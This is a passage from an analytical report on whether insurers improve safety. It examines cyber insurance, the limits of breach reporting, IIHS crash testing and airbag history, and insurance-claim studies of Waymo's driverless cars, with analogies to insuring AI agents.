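It is harder to say how far insurance has pushed up ransoms. Woods and Wolff chart steep increases using figures from Coveware, a firm that negotiates with ransomware gangs, but the figures don't separate insured victims from uninsured ones. The increases may instead reflect gangs getting better at finding victims who had little choice but to pay. A ransom recorded in a claims file is also poor evidence of how bad the victim's security was, since it mostly reflects how much the gang thought the victim would pay.

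Some carriers responded to ransomware by handing their underwriting to managing general agents with better technology, and others bought such agents. An agent's tools may assess a customer's security much better than a questionnaire does, but an agent on commission earns more by accepting the customer.

### Schwarcz and Wolff's case

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a roundtable on how to grow the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would use their claims to learn which safeguards worked, reward customers who adopted them with lower premiums, and update the requirements every year, much faster than a regulator could. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that the market grew but insurers did almost none of this. In an earlier history of the industry, *Cyberinsurance Policy*, Josephine Wolff found that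 the insurance had neither improved security nor reduced cyber risks.

Their explanation starts with how hard it is to inspect a large company's network. An insurer can ask whether an applicant uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. The applicant can answer yes in good faith but have forgotten a few old accounts that need only a password. Finding those accounts takes experts and time. Brokers and customers push for a simple assessment, and an insurer that insists on a more thorough one may lose the sale.

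Most cyber insurers therefore base prices mainly on a company's revenue and industry. If the airline spends $200,000 on better security and its premium stays the same, the insurer gets part of the benefit and the airline gets no discount. Schwarcz and Wolff think this leads companies to conclude that insurers don't much care what they do about security.

Insurers also don't know which safeguards to demand. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out that even an insurer's own claims records often don't show which protections a customer had when attackers got in. Attackers also change their methods, so good records can go out of date. Insurers failed to anticipate the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled premiums for many customers.

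Finally, shared operating systems and cloud providers expose cyber insurers to many losses at once, much as shared models expose AI insurers. Many cyber insurers now exclude attacks by foreign states or on critical infrastructure, and some have added the AI exclusions that Phillips (2026) criticizes in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be worse for AI, because companies rarely have to report AI failures and there is less agreement about which safeguards work. They make exceptions for crashes of self-driving cars, which are hard to hide, and for narrow performance guarantees of the kind Munich Re sells. They concede that many AI failures are accidents, which should in theory be easier to predict than crime, but they think the technology changes too fast for this to help much.

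That seems to underrate testing, because an insurer can test each new version of the airline's agent without waiting for claims. The argument about competition is harder to answer, since a customer with a mediocre agent has a strong incentive to choose an insurer that doesn't test.

### How lawyers keep breach findings off paper

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that insurers rarely learn much about what went wrong in the breaches they pay for, mainly because of lawyers.

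In American law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, including those with experts the lawyer needs. Work-product immunity protects material that lawyers and their experts prepare because they expect a lawsuit. A court may refuse both protections if the company would have wanted the same investigation anyway for ordinary business reasons. Lawyers therefore try to make the investigation look as much like legal work as possible.

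Suppose attackers steal passenger records from the airline. A typical response might go like this:

1. The airline calls the emergency number on its cyber policy, which may lead straight to a law firm.
2. The law firm and the airline sign a contract with a team of forensic investigators, under which the investigators work for the lawyers. Many lawyers prefer a team that has never worked for the airline, because a court might see its regular security firm as doing routine business.
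3. The investigators can ask the airline's staff for data directly, but the lawyers want to be present for any discussion of what the airline did wrong. They also limit which employees hear the conclusions.
4. The lawyers tell the investigators not to write a final report, or edit the report closely. One lawyer's guidelines were "no adjectives, no adverbs". Recommendations are especially unwelcome, because if the airline follows only three out of nine, a future plaintiff can ask about the other six.
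5. The insurer gets a phone call, in which the lawyers answer factual questions. One broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but wouldn't let them keep copies or take photographs.

Lawyers grew more cautious about written breach reports after a case involving the bank Capital One. In 2019 a thief took data on 100 million of its customers. The bank and its law firm hired the security company Mandiant, which wrote a full report on how the defenses had failed and what to fix. Customers sued, and in 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give them the report. The court noted that the bank had a contract with Mandiant before the breach and had shared the report with technical and management staff. Many lawyers concluded that it was safer not to have a report written, since plaintiffs might obtain it. One said that the share of cases with a written report had fallen from about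 75% before the ruling to 25% or less afterward.

Schwarcz and colleagues based their study on 69 interviews, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes, with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. An earlier study had examined 24 insurers' lists of approved firms, and they approached all ten law firms that appeared on more than two of those lists. They interviewed lawyers from 70% of these firms, and investigators from 65% of the security firms with similar ties to major cyber insurers.

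None of the 23 lawyers interviewed encouraged a final written report in every case, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Insurers almost never received written findings.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is across the country. Investigators also have reasons to complain about lawyers who restrict their work, but the lawyers described the same practices. Those lawyers came from firms that handle a large share of insured breaches, so the practices are probably widespread.

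The reports that do exist are also a biased sample, because lawyers were more willing to commission one when attackers had breached a well-defended company. An insurer that studied only these reports would therefore see too many sophisticated attacks and too few companies that had neglected basic security.

Insurers tolerate this partly because they share the airline's interest in secrecy. The same policy usually pays for lawsuits over the breach, so a frank report could cost the insurer money. Some insurers also worried that demanding more would drive customers away. Underwriters wanted to see the reports more than claims staff did, and one insurer admitted that most of the industry wouldn't know how to read them. After the ransomware losses of 2020, one underwriter rebuilt their company's model from personal understanding "and not from real data".

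Breaches of payment card data are an exception. The card industry's rules require an investigation by a certified outside firm, which must share its findings with the industry's standards council. Companies comply because they have agreed to those rules by contract, so responses to breaches don't have to be secret.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting documents produced in a breach investigation, whether or not a lawyer is involved, while requiring companies to disclose a standard set of facts. Investigators could then write down what they found, and plaintiffs would still have those facts to use.

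The same habits could easily spread to AI. If the airline's agent started revealing passengers' bookings to strangers, the logs would still contain the conversations, but there might be no written record of why it happened or whether a cheap safeguard would have stopped it.

### Scanning and required safeguards

Trout agrees that cyber insurers struggled to see what their customers were doing, but says they have recently begun to solve the problem. They now continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses instead of relying only on an annual questionnaire. They also work with cloud providers, which already hold much of the information insurers need.

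Scanning takes some control of the data away from the customer. Unlike a questionnaire, a scan can find an unprotected server that the customer has forgotten about, but it will miss weaknesses that are invisible from outside, such as backups that don't work. A cloud provider can see more of the customer's internal systems, but it may be reluctant to pass on evidence that its product was at fault because it has its own reputation to protect.

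Insurers have also come to agree on some minimum requirements. Trout's examples are multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection and response (software that watches laptops and servers for signs of an attack). An insurer doesn't need precise prices to impose such requirements. It can refuse to cover companies without the software even if it doesn't know whether the software would cut a customer's risk by 20% or 60%. Similarly, an insurer covering an AI agent could require a person to approve every refund over $500, even if it couldn't estimate the agent's error rate.

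It is less clear how much credit insurers deserve for the spread of these safeguards. Riedenstein writes that insurers' nervousness about cyber risk in the 2010s made multi-factor authentication standard. But Woods and Wolff write that for most of that decade insurers had little influence on customers' security before a breach. Insurers more likely tightened their requirements after the ransomware losses, when cover was expensive and they could turn applicants away. Companies had also seen others pay ransoms, and some would have bought better protection without pressure from an insurer.

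The Geneva Association goes further than Trout and says cyber insurance has evolved to help companies reduce threats as well as cover their costs. Daniel Woods, who co-wrote the study of breach lawyers, is also more hopeful than that study might suggest. In *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*, he argues that technologists who understand and measure cyber risk can motivate customers to improve. Schwarcz and Wolff might not deny that this is possible, but they complain that insurers had two decades to do it and mostly didn't.

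### A profitable insurer and a safer customer

Trout's other reply is that cyber insurance is profitable, so insurers must be pricing the risk reasonably well overall. In 2017 the computer worms WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world and caused insured losses of about $60 million and $3 billion, respectively. American cyber insurers still had a loss ratio of only 32.4% that year. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused up to $1.5 billion in insured losses, and early reports showed no large rise in premiums.

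The 2017 figure is weak evidence. Chubb's premiums and market share imply that the American cyber market was worth about $2 billion in 2018. A loss ratio of 32.4% on a market that size means about $650 million in claims of every kind. Most of NotPetya's $3 billion must therefore have fallen on other kinds of policy or on insurers in other countries, which may be why cyber insurers did well that year.

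Trout attributes the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 to the COVID-19 pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers and gave criminals new ways to deceive them. The pandemic probably made the losses worse, but it can't be the whole explanation, because most of the insurers in Woods and Wolff's figures already had higher loss ratios in 2019 than in 2018.

Loss ratios then fell again, but a lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean that customers have become safer, because premiums can grow faster than claims. Woods and Wolff reproduce figures from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which American state regulators coordinate, and twelve large insurers have complete entries for both 2020 and 2022. Their combined premiums rose from about $1.97 billion to $3.89 billion. Their claims, estimated roughly by multiplying each insurer's premiums by its loss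 ratio, rose about 43%, from $1.43 billion to $2.05 billion. Their combined loss ratio therefore fell from 73% to 53%.

Whether the average customer became safer depends on how much of the extra premium came from higher prices and how much from additional cover.

| If average prices rose by | Amount of cover sold | Claims for the same amount of cover |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Up 98% | Down 27% |
| 38% | Up 43% | No change |
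| 100% | Down 1% | Up 45% |

Since many customers saw their premiums double or triple, the average price could well have risen by more than 38%. In that case, claims for a given amount of cover went up while insurers' results improved. Insurers also changed what they covered and whom they accepted, so the table isn't enough to settle the question, but it shows that a falling loss ratio is weak evidence of better security.

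Comparing one insurer with another doesn't help much either. In 2021, AIG's cyber loss ratio was about 131% and Hartford's was 16%. Hartford may have been better at recognizing secure companies, or it may have sold narrower policies to customers that criminals found less attractive.

Trout accepts most of this. Good pricing in total is weak evidence that insurers price each customer well, and Trout notes that exclusions and low limits for catastrophes also contributed to the profits. Trout's case for crude premiums doesn't require insurers to price each customer well, but it concerns companies' incentives rather than what outsiders can learn.

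The size of the market is uncertain. Chubb's figures imply that American cyber premiums had reached about $7 billion by 2022. Abraham and Sharkey put the American market at $16.6 billion, but that is so close to AIUC's worldwide figure that it may also be a worldwide total.

### Finding out which safeguards work

Insurers have records of their customers' safeguards and claims, which most security researchers lack. But comparing these records can badly overstate or understate how well the safeguards work.

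Suppose multi-factor authentication, when properly installed, cuts a company's chance of a claim from 4% a year to 1%. An insurer compares customers who say they use it with customers who say they don't. If 40% of those who say yes have left a gap that attackers can exploit, and so still face the 4% risk, the group's claim rate will be 2.2%. The insurer will see a 45% reduction, although the safeguard cuts risk by 75% when properly installed.

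Now suppose the safeguard does nothing, but companies that have it also tend to fix software flaws quickly and train their staff. Those habits alone could bring their claim rate down to 2.2%. The insurer would see the same 45% reduction and might require every customer to buy the safeguard even though it doesn't work.

An insurer could separate these cases by requiring the safeguard as each policy comes up for renewal. Customers who renewed in January would have to add it months before similar customers who renewed in September, and the insurer could compare the two groups' claims during those months. Forensic findings would help even more, because they could show whether attackers entered through an account that lacked the safeguard, but lawyers prefer not to put those findings in writing.

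Studies that look only at victims have the more basic problem of lacking a comparison group. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 survey by IBM, which sells security products, in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application. Of those, 97% had no proper access controls for their AI systems. That figure means little without the equivalent for companies that hadn't suffered a breach. If 97% of them also lacked access controls, the survey would provide no evidence that the controls help.

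The Geneva Association notes that insurers may bundle their policies with security advice, monitoring and alerts. An insurer that offers monitoring has a commercial interest in a study showing that monitored customers make fewer claims, because that result helps sell both the service and the policy. The study could still be right, and the insurer does save money if the service prevents losses. To check it, outsiders would need the number of customers in each group, their claim rates and the results for safeguards that made no difference.

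Some of the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed had a low opinion of security firms' assessments for similar reasons. They complained that the reports were full of red warnings that seemed designed to frighten the client into buying more services, and they often had the reports toned down. The lawyers had their own interest in milder reports, because an alarming one could help a plaintiff after a breach. Both advisers' interests could therefore distort the report the client received.

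### Who ended up collecting the data

Even a large insurer sees only a few expensive breaches a year, so insurers would all learn faster if they pooled their claims data. But an insurer that has spent years working out which customers are risky has little reason to tell its competitors, who could then take the safer customers and leave it with the riskier ones.

In 2022, ten years after the roundtable, President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. Where applicable, they must describe the weaknesses the attackers exploited and the defenses that were in place, information that is often missing from insurers' claims files. Schwarcz and Wolff think the reporting could have started twenty years earlier if officials hadn't assumed that insurers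 would do the job.

Reporting to the department is also limited, because it doesn't cover most businesses and the victim still decides what to investigate and how to describe it. Schwarcz and colleagues would extend reporting to every severe incident. They also suggest tools that would automatically preserve evidence before the company or its lawyers can decide what to keep.

State regulators have made public the premiums and loss ratios of the largest American cyber insurers, which is more than AI insurers publish today. Those figures show how much AIG lost on cyber insurance in 2021, but not which defenses its customers had when they were breached.

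## How car insurers came to test cars

American car insurers publish far more of what they learn than cyber insurers do. Anyone can look up a car's crash-test results from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, and compare the insurance losses of different models. People who expect insurers to make AI safer often point to this record. Trout says insurers' crash ratings and lobbying for airbags contributed to a 90% fall in road deaths per mile over the twentieth century, but the ratings can explain very little of that fall because IIHS didn't issue any until 1995. Insurers also didn't campaign for safer cars at first.

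### From driver education to crash research

Three insurance associations, representing 80% of the American car insurance market, founded IIHS in 1959. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, the institute did little research of its own in its first decade and mainly passed insurers' money to universities and other safety groups.

Carmakers argued in those years that careless drivers caused crashes and that better design could do little to make serious crashes survivable. Wiley (2014), in *Access to Health Care as an Incentive for Healthy Behavior*, writes that insurers initially sided with the carmakers and promoted driver education and traffic laws over design standards. This is odd, because insurers paid for many of the injuries.

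In the 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader accused carmakers and insurers of financing safety groups as a cheap alternative to building safer vehicles, according to *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021). Nader also said that insurers had known about unsafe designs for years, and that carmakers had confidentially compensated them for claims. If this is true, insurers had evidence that could have warned the public and took money while it stayed private. Weingroff reports these claims as Nader's accusations, not as established facts.

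At least one insurer did take car design seriously. In the 1950s, Liberty Mutual's chief engineer, Frank Crandell, led the building of a prototype for a safer car, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Insurers Can Be Sentinels for Health and Safety* (2023).

Wiley credits injury epidemiologists with convincing insurers that better cars would prevent more injuries and save more money than better drivers would. William Haddon, a physician, was the most important of these researchers for IIHS. He ran the federal government's new traffic safety agencies from 1966 until February 1969, when he left to become president of the institute. IIHS's board had already voted in 1968 to turn it into a research organization, according to The News Wheel's *Insurance Institute for Highway Safety*, so Haddon carried out a change that insurers had chosen.

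The new research also helped insurers financially. IIHS says insurers told it to collect data on crashes and on the cost of repairing damaged cars. It began testing bumpers in 1969, and the results led to the first federal bumper standard. Weak bumpers rarely cause deaths, but they make minor collisions expensive for insurers. The institute ran further low-speed tests from 1992 to 2010. IIHS's *Membership* describes the reports as especially useful to insurers when a claimed injury doesn't seem to fit the damage to the car, so insurers can use them to dispute claims.

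### Comparing one model with another

In 1972 IIHS set up the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) to pool insurers' claims and publish the results by make and model. Insurers that collect about 85% of American premiums for private cars now contribute data. The records cover six kinds of insurance, including cover for damage to the customer's own car, damage to other people's property, and injuries. They also show the exposure, the policy's limit and deductible, where the owner keeps the car, and who drives it.

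Analysts need those details because different people buy different cars. In an invented example, two models each have 10,000 vehicle-years of exposure (a vehicle-year is one car insured for one year), but young drivers prefer Model A.

| | Young drivers | Older drivers | All drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 800 claims in 8,000 vehicle-years (10%) | 100 claims in 2,000 vehicle-years (5%) | 900 claims (9%) |
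| Model B | 240 claims in 2,000 vehicle-years (12%) | 480 claims in 8,000 vehicle-years (6%) | 720 claims (7.2%) |

Model A has a higher claim rate overall, but Model B has a higher rate within each age group. If half of each model's drivers were young, the claim rates would be 7.5% for Model A and 9% for Model B. Analysts can adjust in the same way for where owners keep their cars, and they can use a statistical model to adjust for many such differences at once. But no adjustment can correct for something the insurers didn't record, such as whether a 45-year-old with no past claims drives cautiously or has been lucky.

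One of the first findings from HLDI's comparisons was that small cars had higher collision losses than large ones, although many people thought small cars were better at avoiding crashes. HLDI later found that cars with electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, had 15% to 17% lower collision losses. Careful drivers may have been more likely to buy it, but separate IIHS research also found a large reduction in serious crashes. The federal government now requires it on all new passenger vehicles.

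HLDI has also published findings that disappointed safety campaigners. It concluded that neither state bans on texting nor state bans on handheld phones reduced crashes. An organization that only wanted to promote road safety laws might have withheld that result.

HLDI can make these comparisons because every car has a vehicle identification number. Its software can use the number to look up a car's make, model year and series, and its database lists the safety features available on each version. AI insurers that pooled their claims today would have trouble sorting them by AI model, because they often don't know which models their customers use.

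The Cato Institute points out that pooling claims data is most valuable to small insurers, which have little of their own. A large insurer could learn much of the same from its own claims and gives its competitors more than it receives. Some insurers seem to withhold their claims data, since IIHS's members write 94% of premiums but those supplying claims write only about 85%. The public can read HLDI's results for each model, but only members can use the underlying database.

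### The fight over airbags

In 1969, the federal agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first proposed that cars protect occupants automatically, with airbags in mind. Nishida (1996), in *The U.S. Air Bag Regulations*, writes that carmakers were generally positive about the idea at first but opposed it by 1973. They feared that customers wouldn't pay for airbags and that injured people would sue over them. General Motors planned to sell 100,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s but sold only about 10,000.

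Insurers supported airbags from early on. IIHS crash-tested them and showed highlights to a congressional committee, and Allstate's chief executive, Archie Boe, campaigned for them in the late 1970s. In 1981, under President Reagan, NHTSA withdrew the requirement for automatic protection. State Farm, a large car insurer, sued. A federal appeals court rejected the agency's decision in 1982, as did the Supreme Court in 1983.

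The 1983 decision didn't put airbags in cars, so the victory was less complete than IIHS suggests in calling the decision a ruling "in favor of insurers' efforts to get airbags in cars". The government issued a new requirement in 1984, which carmakers could meet with either airbags or seat belts that fastened automatically. They fitted such belts to about 27 million new cars between 1987 and 1994. In 1991, Congress passed a law requiring airbags, but it didn't take full effect for cars until September 1997.

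Insurers expected to make money from airbags. Nishida explains that premiums usually take several years to adjust when claims fall. If airbags cut expected injury claims on a car by $30 a year, and premiums took three years to follow, the insurer would keep an extra $90. Nishida also cites a 1994 report by Kneuper and colleagues, who argued that airbags would shift claims from injuries to damaged cars. Insurers prefer claims for damaged cars because repair bills are easier to predict than jury awards. Safer roads could eventually shrink the insurance business, but Nishida thought airbags were unlikely to reduce claims enough for that to matter.

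Insurers had a financial motive for promoting airbags, but NHTSA's estimates from 1984 support their position. The agency estimated that, compared with no restraint, an airbag alone would prevent 20% to 40% of deaths in crashes, a lap and shoulder belt 40% to 50%, and the two together 45% to 55%. Belts were better than airbags for anyone who wore them, but only 11% of drivers did in 1982. By 1994, after states had made wearing belts compulsory, 67% did. The table applies the midpoints of NHTSA's ranges to both years.

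| Share of people wearing belts | Deaths prevented by belts alone | Deaths prevented with airbags in every car | Gain from airbags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 5% | 32% | 27 percentage points |
| 67% | 30% | 43% | 13 percentage points |

On these estimates, airbags would have saved many lives in either year, but the increase in belt use halved the airbags' value. In 1994, an insurer still relying on the 1982 figure for belt use could therefore have badly overstated the benefit of airbags. Estimates of an AI safeguard's value could go out of date in the same way if developers add other protections.

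Someone who saw only insurance claims might have concluded that airbags made cars more dangerous. Reason's *Nanny State* (1996) reports that IIHS found 24% fewer deaths in frontal crashes with airbags than with seat belts alone. It contrasts this with a 1995 study by the economists Steven Peterson, George Hoffer and Edward Millner, in which cars with airbags had more injury claims and more collision claims than cars without them. Peterson thought that people drove more aggressively because they felt protected. Alternatively, risky drivers may have been more likely to choose cars with airbags. Replacing an airbag after a crash is also expensive, which could make collision claims larger, though not more frequent. The two findings could both be correct, because IIHS measured deaths in frontal crashes while the economists measured claims of many kinds.

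Airbags could also cause harm. *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities* (2004) examines how safety advocates responded in the mid-1990s to the accusation that airbags were killing dozens of people. Carmakers had been concerned in the early 1970s about the danger to standing children, among other things. An institute that had promoted airbags for years had a reputation to protect when evidence of harm appeared, even though its funders would have saved money by finding the problem early.

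### Research and lobbying

IIHS tells prospective members that it doesn't lobby, but its own timeline counts it among the safety advocates who "lobbied for decades" for an airbag requirement. The institute may have changed its practice, or it may define lobbying more narrowly when it describes its charitable status. Either way, a reader of its airbag research in the 1970s would have been right to treat it as the work of a participant in the dispute.

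Insurers have had a separate organization for campaigns since 1989, when several of them joined consumer groups to form Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety. It pushed for mandatory safety features and a return to the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported that the insurers hoped safer cars would help control the rising cost of insurance.

Not every insurer funded the campaign group. *Tapping Into the Vast Safety Potential of “Loss Prevention”* (Nader, 2024) criticizes GEICO, one of the largest car insurers, for still not contributing 35 years later, although it costs each insurer only about $200,000 a year. GEICO would benefit from safer cars whether or not it contributed. But it does help to fund IIHS, so its failure to fund the campaign group is weak evidence that it doesn't care about safety.

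### The crash-test ratings

IIHS opened its own test center in Virginia in 1992 and began rating cars three years later. Its first test simulated a head-on crash between two identical cars, each going a little under 40 miles an hour and overlapping by 40% of their width. About half of the first vehicles were rated marginal or poor, the two lowest ratings. Carmakers know that buyers consult the ratings, so they design cars with the tests in mind. Virtually every vehicle since the 2013 model year has earned the top rating, good.

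Once every car passes a crash test, buyers can't use it to choose between cars, a problem AI benchmarks share. IIHS responds by adding harder tests. In 2012 it introduced a frontal crash with only a 25% overlap on the driver's side, and most vehicles initially did badly. Carmakers improved the driver's side over the next few years, and in 2017 IIHS began testing the passenger's side too. In 2022 it added a second dummy to its original test to measure protection for people in the back seat. These additions suggest that passing a crash test doesn't guarantee safety in crashes the test leaves out.

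The institute estimates that its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. IIHS (2026) compared death rates on the road for vehicles rated good and vehicles rated lower, then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of vehicles rated good hadn't risen. It valued the lives saved at $538 billion, nearly 900 times the $600 million that insurers gave the institute over those years.

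The estimate credits the ratings with the whole increase in vehicles rated good, although carmakers would have made some improvements anyway because of federal rules, lawsuits or competition. Calling it a return on investment is also generous, because the $600 million doesn't include what carmakers and their customers paid for stronger cars. IIHS has an interest in a high figure, which it can show to the insurers that fund it. But even if the ratings caused only a tenth of the improvement, they would have saved more than 4,800 people.

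The study's first step, in which IIHS checked its ratings against road deaths, matters more for AI insurance than the total. Nobody has published a similar check of AIUC's certificates. Careful drivers may prefer highly rated cars, so the comparison could overstate the benefit of a good rating, but outsiders at least have a result to debate.

### Partial automation

IIHS and HLDI have also studied partial automation, where a car steers and controls its speed but the driver must keep watching the road. Under IIHS's guidelines, such systems should share control with the driver, have built-in limits, and give increasingly insistent reminders when the driver's attention wanders.

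In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards in 14 of these systems. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The ratings measured how well a system keeps drivers attentive and prevents misuse, not how often cars using it crash. In July 2024, the institutes reported that crash and insurance claims data for Nissan and BMW vehicles showed little evidence that partial automation made crashes less frequent.

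Partial automation may prevent some crashes even though insurers have not measured a benefit, because their records can show that a car has the system but usually not whether the driver had turned it on. If drivers use a system for 10% of their miles and it prevents 20% of crashes during those miles, total crashes fall by only about 2%, assuming that crashes would otherwise be equally likely on all miles. Even a large database could miss a difference that small. A 20% increase in crashes while the system was on would be just as hard to detect. Insurers of AI will have the same problem if their records show that a company owns an AI agent but not how much of the company's work the agent does.

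IIHS has also worked with the industry it assesses. CollisionWeek reported in August 2024 that IIHS researchers had joined academics and people from the automated-vehicle and insurance industries in recommending how to evaluate highly automated vehicles. The developers' knowledge probably improved the recommendations, but taking part also gave them some influence over the methods others will use to judge their cars.

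### Who pays for the institute

Insurers fund IIHS in proportion to their car insurance premiums. IIHS has more than 100 members, and together members contributed an average of about $23 million a year between 1999 and 2024. A company with 10% of the members' premiums would have paid about $2.3 million a year, which is very little for a large car insurer. When another insurer joins, everyone else's share falls.

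IIHS's *Member groups* says that insurers and insurance associations wholly support the institute. No carmaker is on the list, so none can threaten to withdraw funding over a poor rating. Two of the funders, Chubb and Munich Re's American subsidiary, belong to groups that are now deciding how to handle AI risk. Both already pay for shared, published research on cars, but neither publishes anything comparable about AI.

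Insurance executives also lead the institute's board. In 2018, the chair passed from an Allstate executive to one from Nationwide, according to Automotive Fleet's *Nationwide Executive Elected IIHS Chairman* (2018). In its plan for 2025 to 2029, IIHS says that keeping current members is its "primary focus" in its dealings with insurers. This arrangement makes the institute independent of carmakers but not of insurers. It is a credible judge of which car protects its driver better, but the public shouldn't rely on it to learn whether insurers underpay crash victims.

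### How much of this AI insurance has

AI insurance doesn't yet bring in enough premiums to support a similar institute. The companies that sell it would also need to share the institute's costs, but AIUC and Armilla each run their own assessments and compete partly on them. A shared assessor would make it harder for either company to advertise better judgment than its rivals.

Unlike carmakers rated by IIHS, AI companies pay for their own AIUC-1 certification audits. They can also refuse to be audited, whereas a carmaker can't stop IIHS from rating its car, because anyone can buy the car and crash it. Outsiders can similarly test some AI agents by talking to them as customers, but they can't see an agent's instructions or test what it does inside a company's private systems.

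Car crashes are also frequent, and almost every state requires drivers to buy liability insurance, as CSIS notes. The records therefore include both careful and careless drivers. Companies, by contrast, choose whether to buy AI insurance and have made few claims on it. Car models also change slowly. The poor rating that IIHS gave the 1996 Chevrolet Blazer applied to every Blazer built from 1995 to 2004, so the institute had years to compare the rating with deaths on the road. An AI developer may replace its model several times before an insurer has settled the first claims.

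AI insurers' tests are cheap and, unlike crash tests, don't destroy the product. The insurers could publish the results, as IIHS does, but mostly keep them private.

Car insurers also had less reason than AI insurers to protect the companies they were judging. They insured drivers, and a car's flaws cost them money whichever driver was at fault. If they could show that a defect caused a crash, they could try to recover the payout from the carmaker. IIHS says some members use its recall data for this. An insurer covering an airline's AI agent has much less to gain from exposing a fault in the underlying model, since developers such as OpenAI cap what they owe business customers. If the insurer also covers the developer, publishing the fault could lead to more claims against its own customer.

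## Insurance evidence for self-driving cars

Companies have twice used insurers' figures as public evidence that an AI driver is safe. In December 2024, Swiss Re and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, released a study of insurance claims against Waymo's driverless cars. In January 2026, the insurer Lemonade halved its price for every mile a Tesla drives itself, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, cited the cut as a sign of how much the software improves safety. The study counted claims over miles Waymo had already driven, whereas Lemonade based its price on a prediction about claims that mostly hadn't happened yet.

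### The Swiss Re study of Waymo

Waymo (2023) announced a first, smaller study with Swiss Re in September 2023. Over 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix, nobody had made an injury claim against the company. In the second study, the human rate was about one injury claim per million miles. At that rate, average drivers would have had about 3.9 claims over the same distance, with about a 2% chance of having none. So Waymo's cars were very probably better than average, but the first study couldn't show by how much. With no claims observed, the 95% upper bound on the expected number of claims is three, only 23% fewer than 3.9.

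The second study covered 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) gives the results in the first four columns below.

| Type of claim | Expected from human drivers | Against Waymo | Reduction | 95% limits on the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% | 72% to 99% |

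The limits in the last column come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If Waymo's cars averaged 7.2 injury claims over this distance, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing two or fewer. If they averaged 0.24, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing two or more. Compared with the 26 expected claims, these averages are reductions of 72% and 99%. The 92% reduction in injury claims is therefore only a rough estimate, but even a 72% reduction would be large.

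This calculation treats the human benchmark as exact. Random error in the benchmark is tiny, because Swiss Re built it from over 500,000 claims and over 200 billion miles. The larger risk is that the human-driven cars in the benchmark differ from Waymo's in where they drive, what type of vehicle they are or how their claims reach an insurer.

The first study, *Comparative safety performance of autonomous and human drivers* by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, accounted for location by matching zip codes. Suppose human drivers in a busy zip code have five claims per million miles and those in a quiet one have two. If Waymo drives 80% of its miles in the busy zip code and the rest in the quiet one, the right benchmark is 4.4. The plain average of 3.5 would make Waymo look worse than it is.

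The matching can't be perfect, because car insurers usually know where customers keep their cars but not where they drive each mile. People who live in central San Francisco probably drive some of their miles on freeways, where crashes are rarer. That would make the benchmark too low for city streets, so Waymo's real advantage could be larger than the study found.

Di Lillo and colleagues also used liability claims to try to count only crashes for which the driver was responsible. If a human driver runs into the back of a stopped Waymo, the human's insurer normally pays, and the crash doesn't count against Waymo. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, told NBC Bay Area that claims are "not a perfect metric" because insurers pay some of them for reasons other than responsibility. Waymo may attract weak claims because it is a rich company, which would make its record look worse. It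 could also settle small complaints before anyone files a claim, which would make its record look better.

The published totals for the first benchmark, over 600,000 claims in 125 billion miles, give about 4.8 claims per million miles, but those for the second give only about 2.5. Swiss Re may have counted different kinds of claims or policies, and Waymo didn't explain the difference in its announcement. It probably doesn't matter much, because even at the lower rate, human drivers would have had about 63 claims over Waymo's 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 11, which is 83% fewer.

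The second study also compared Waymo with cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years that had features such as automatic emergency braking. This comparison is more relevant to anyone choosing between a Waymo and a fairly new car. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, which implies about 64 and 20 expected claims, respectively. The 95% interval for the injury reduction is 64% to 99%.

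Both injury claims were still open when Waymo announced the results. The count could have fallen if either closed without a payment, or risen, because people can file injury claims long after a crash. About 85% of the 25.3 million miles were new since the first study, so for most of the miles, people had had well under two years to file a claim. If the benchmark came from older years, for which most claims had already arrived, the comparison would overstate Waymo's improvement. Even so, two late claims would have reduced the improvement only from 92% to 85%, and it would have taken about 15 for the 95% limits to include the human rate.

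### Waymo's record since then

Neither company appears to have published a claims study since 2024. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a June paper on pricing liability cover for driverless cars, still draws on the 25.3-million-mile study, although Waymo had passed 200 million miles by then. An update would be much more precise. If Waymo had kept the same claim rate over 270 million miles, it would have had about 21 injury claims against 277 expected, and the 95% confidence limits for the reduction in claims would narrow to 88% and 95%.

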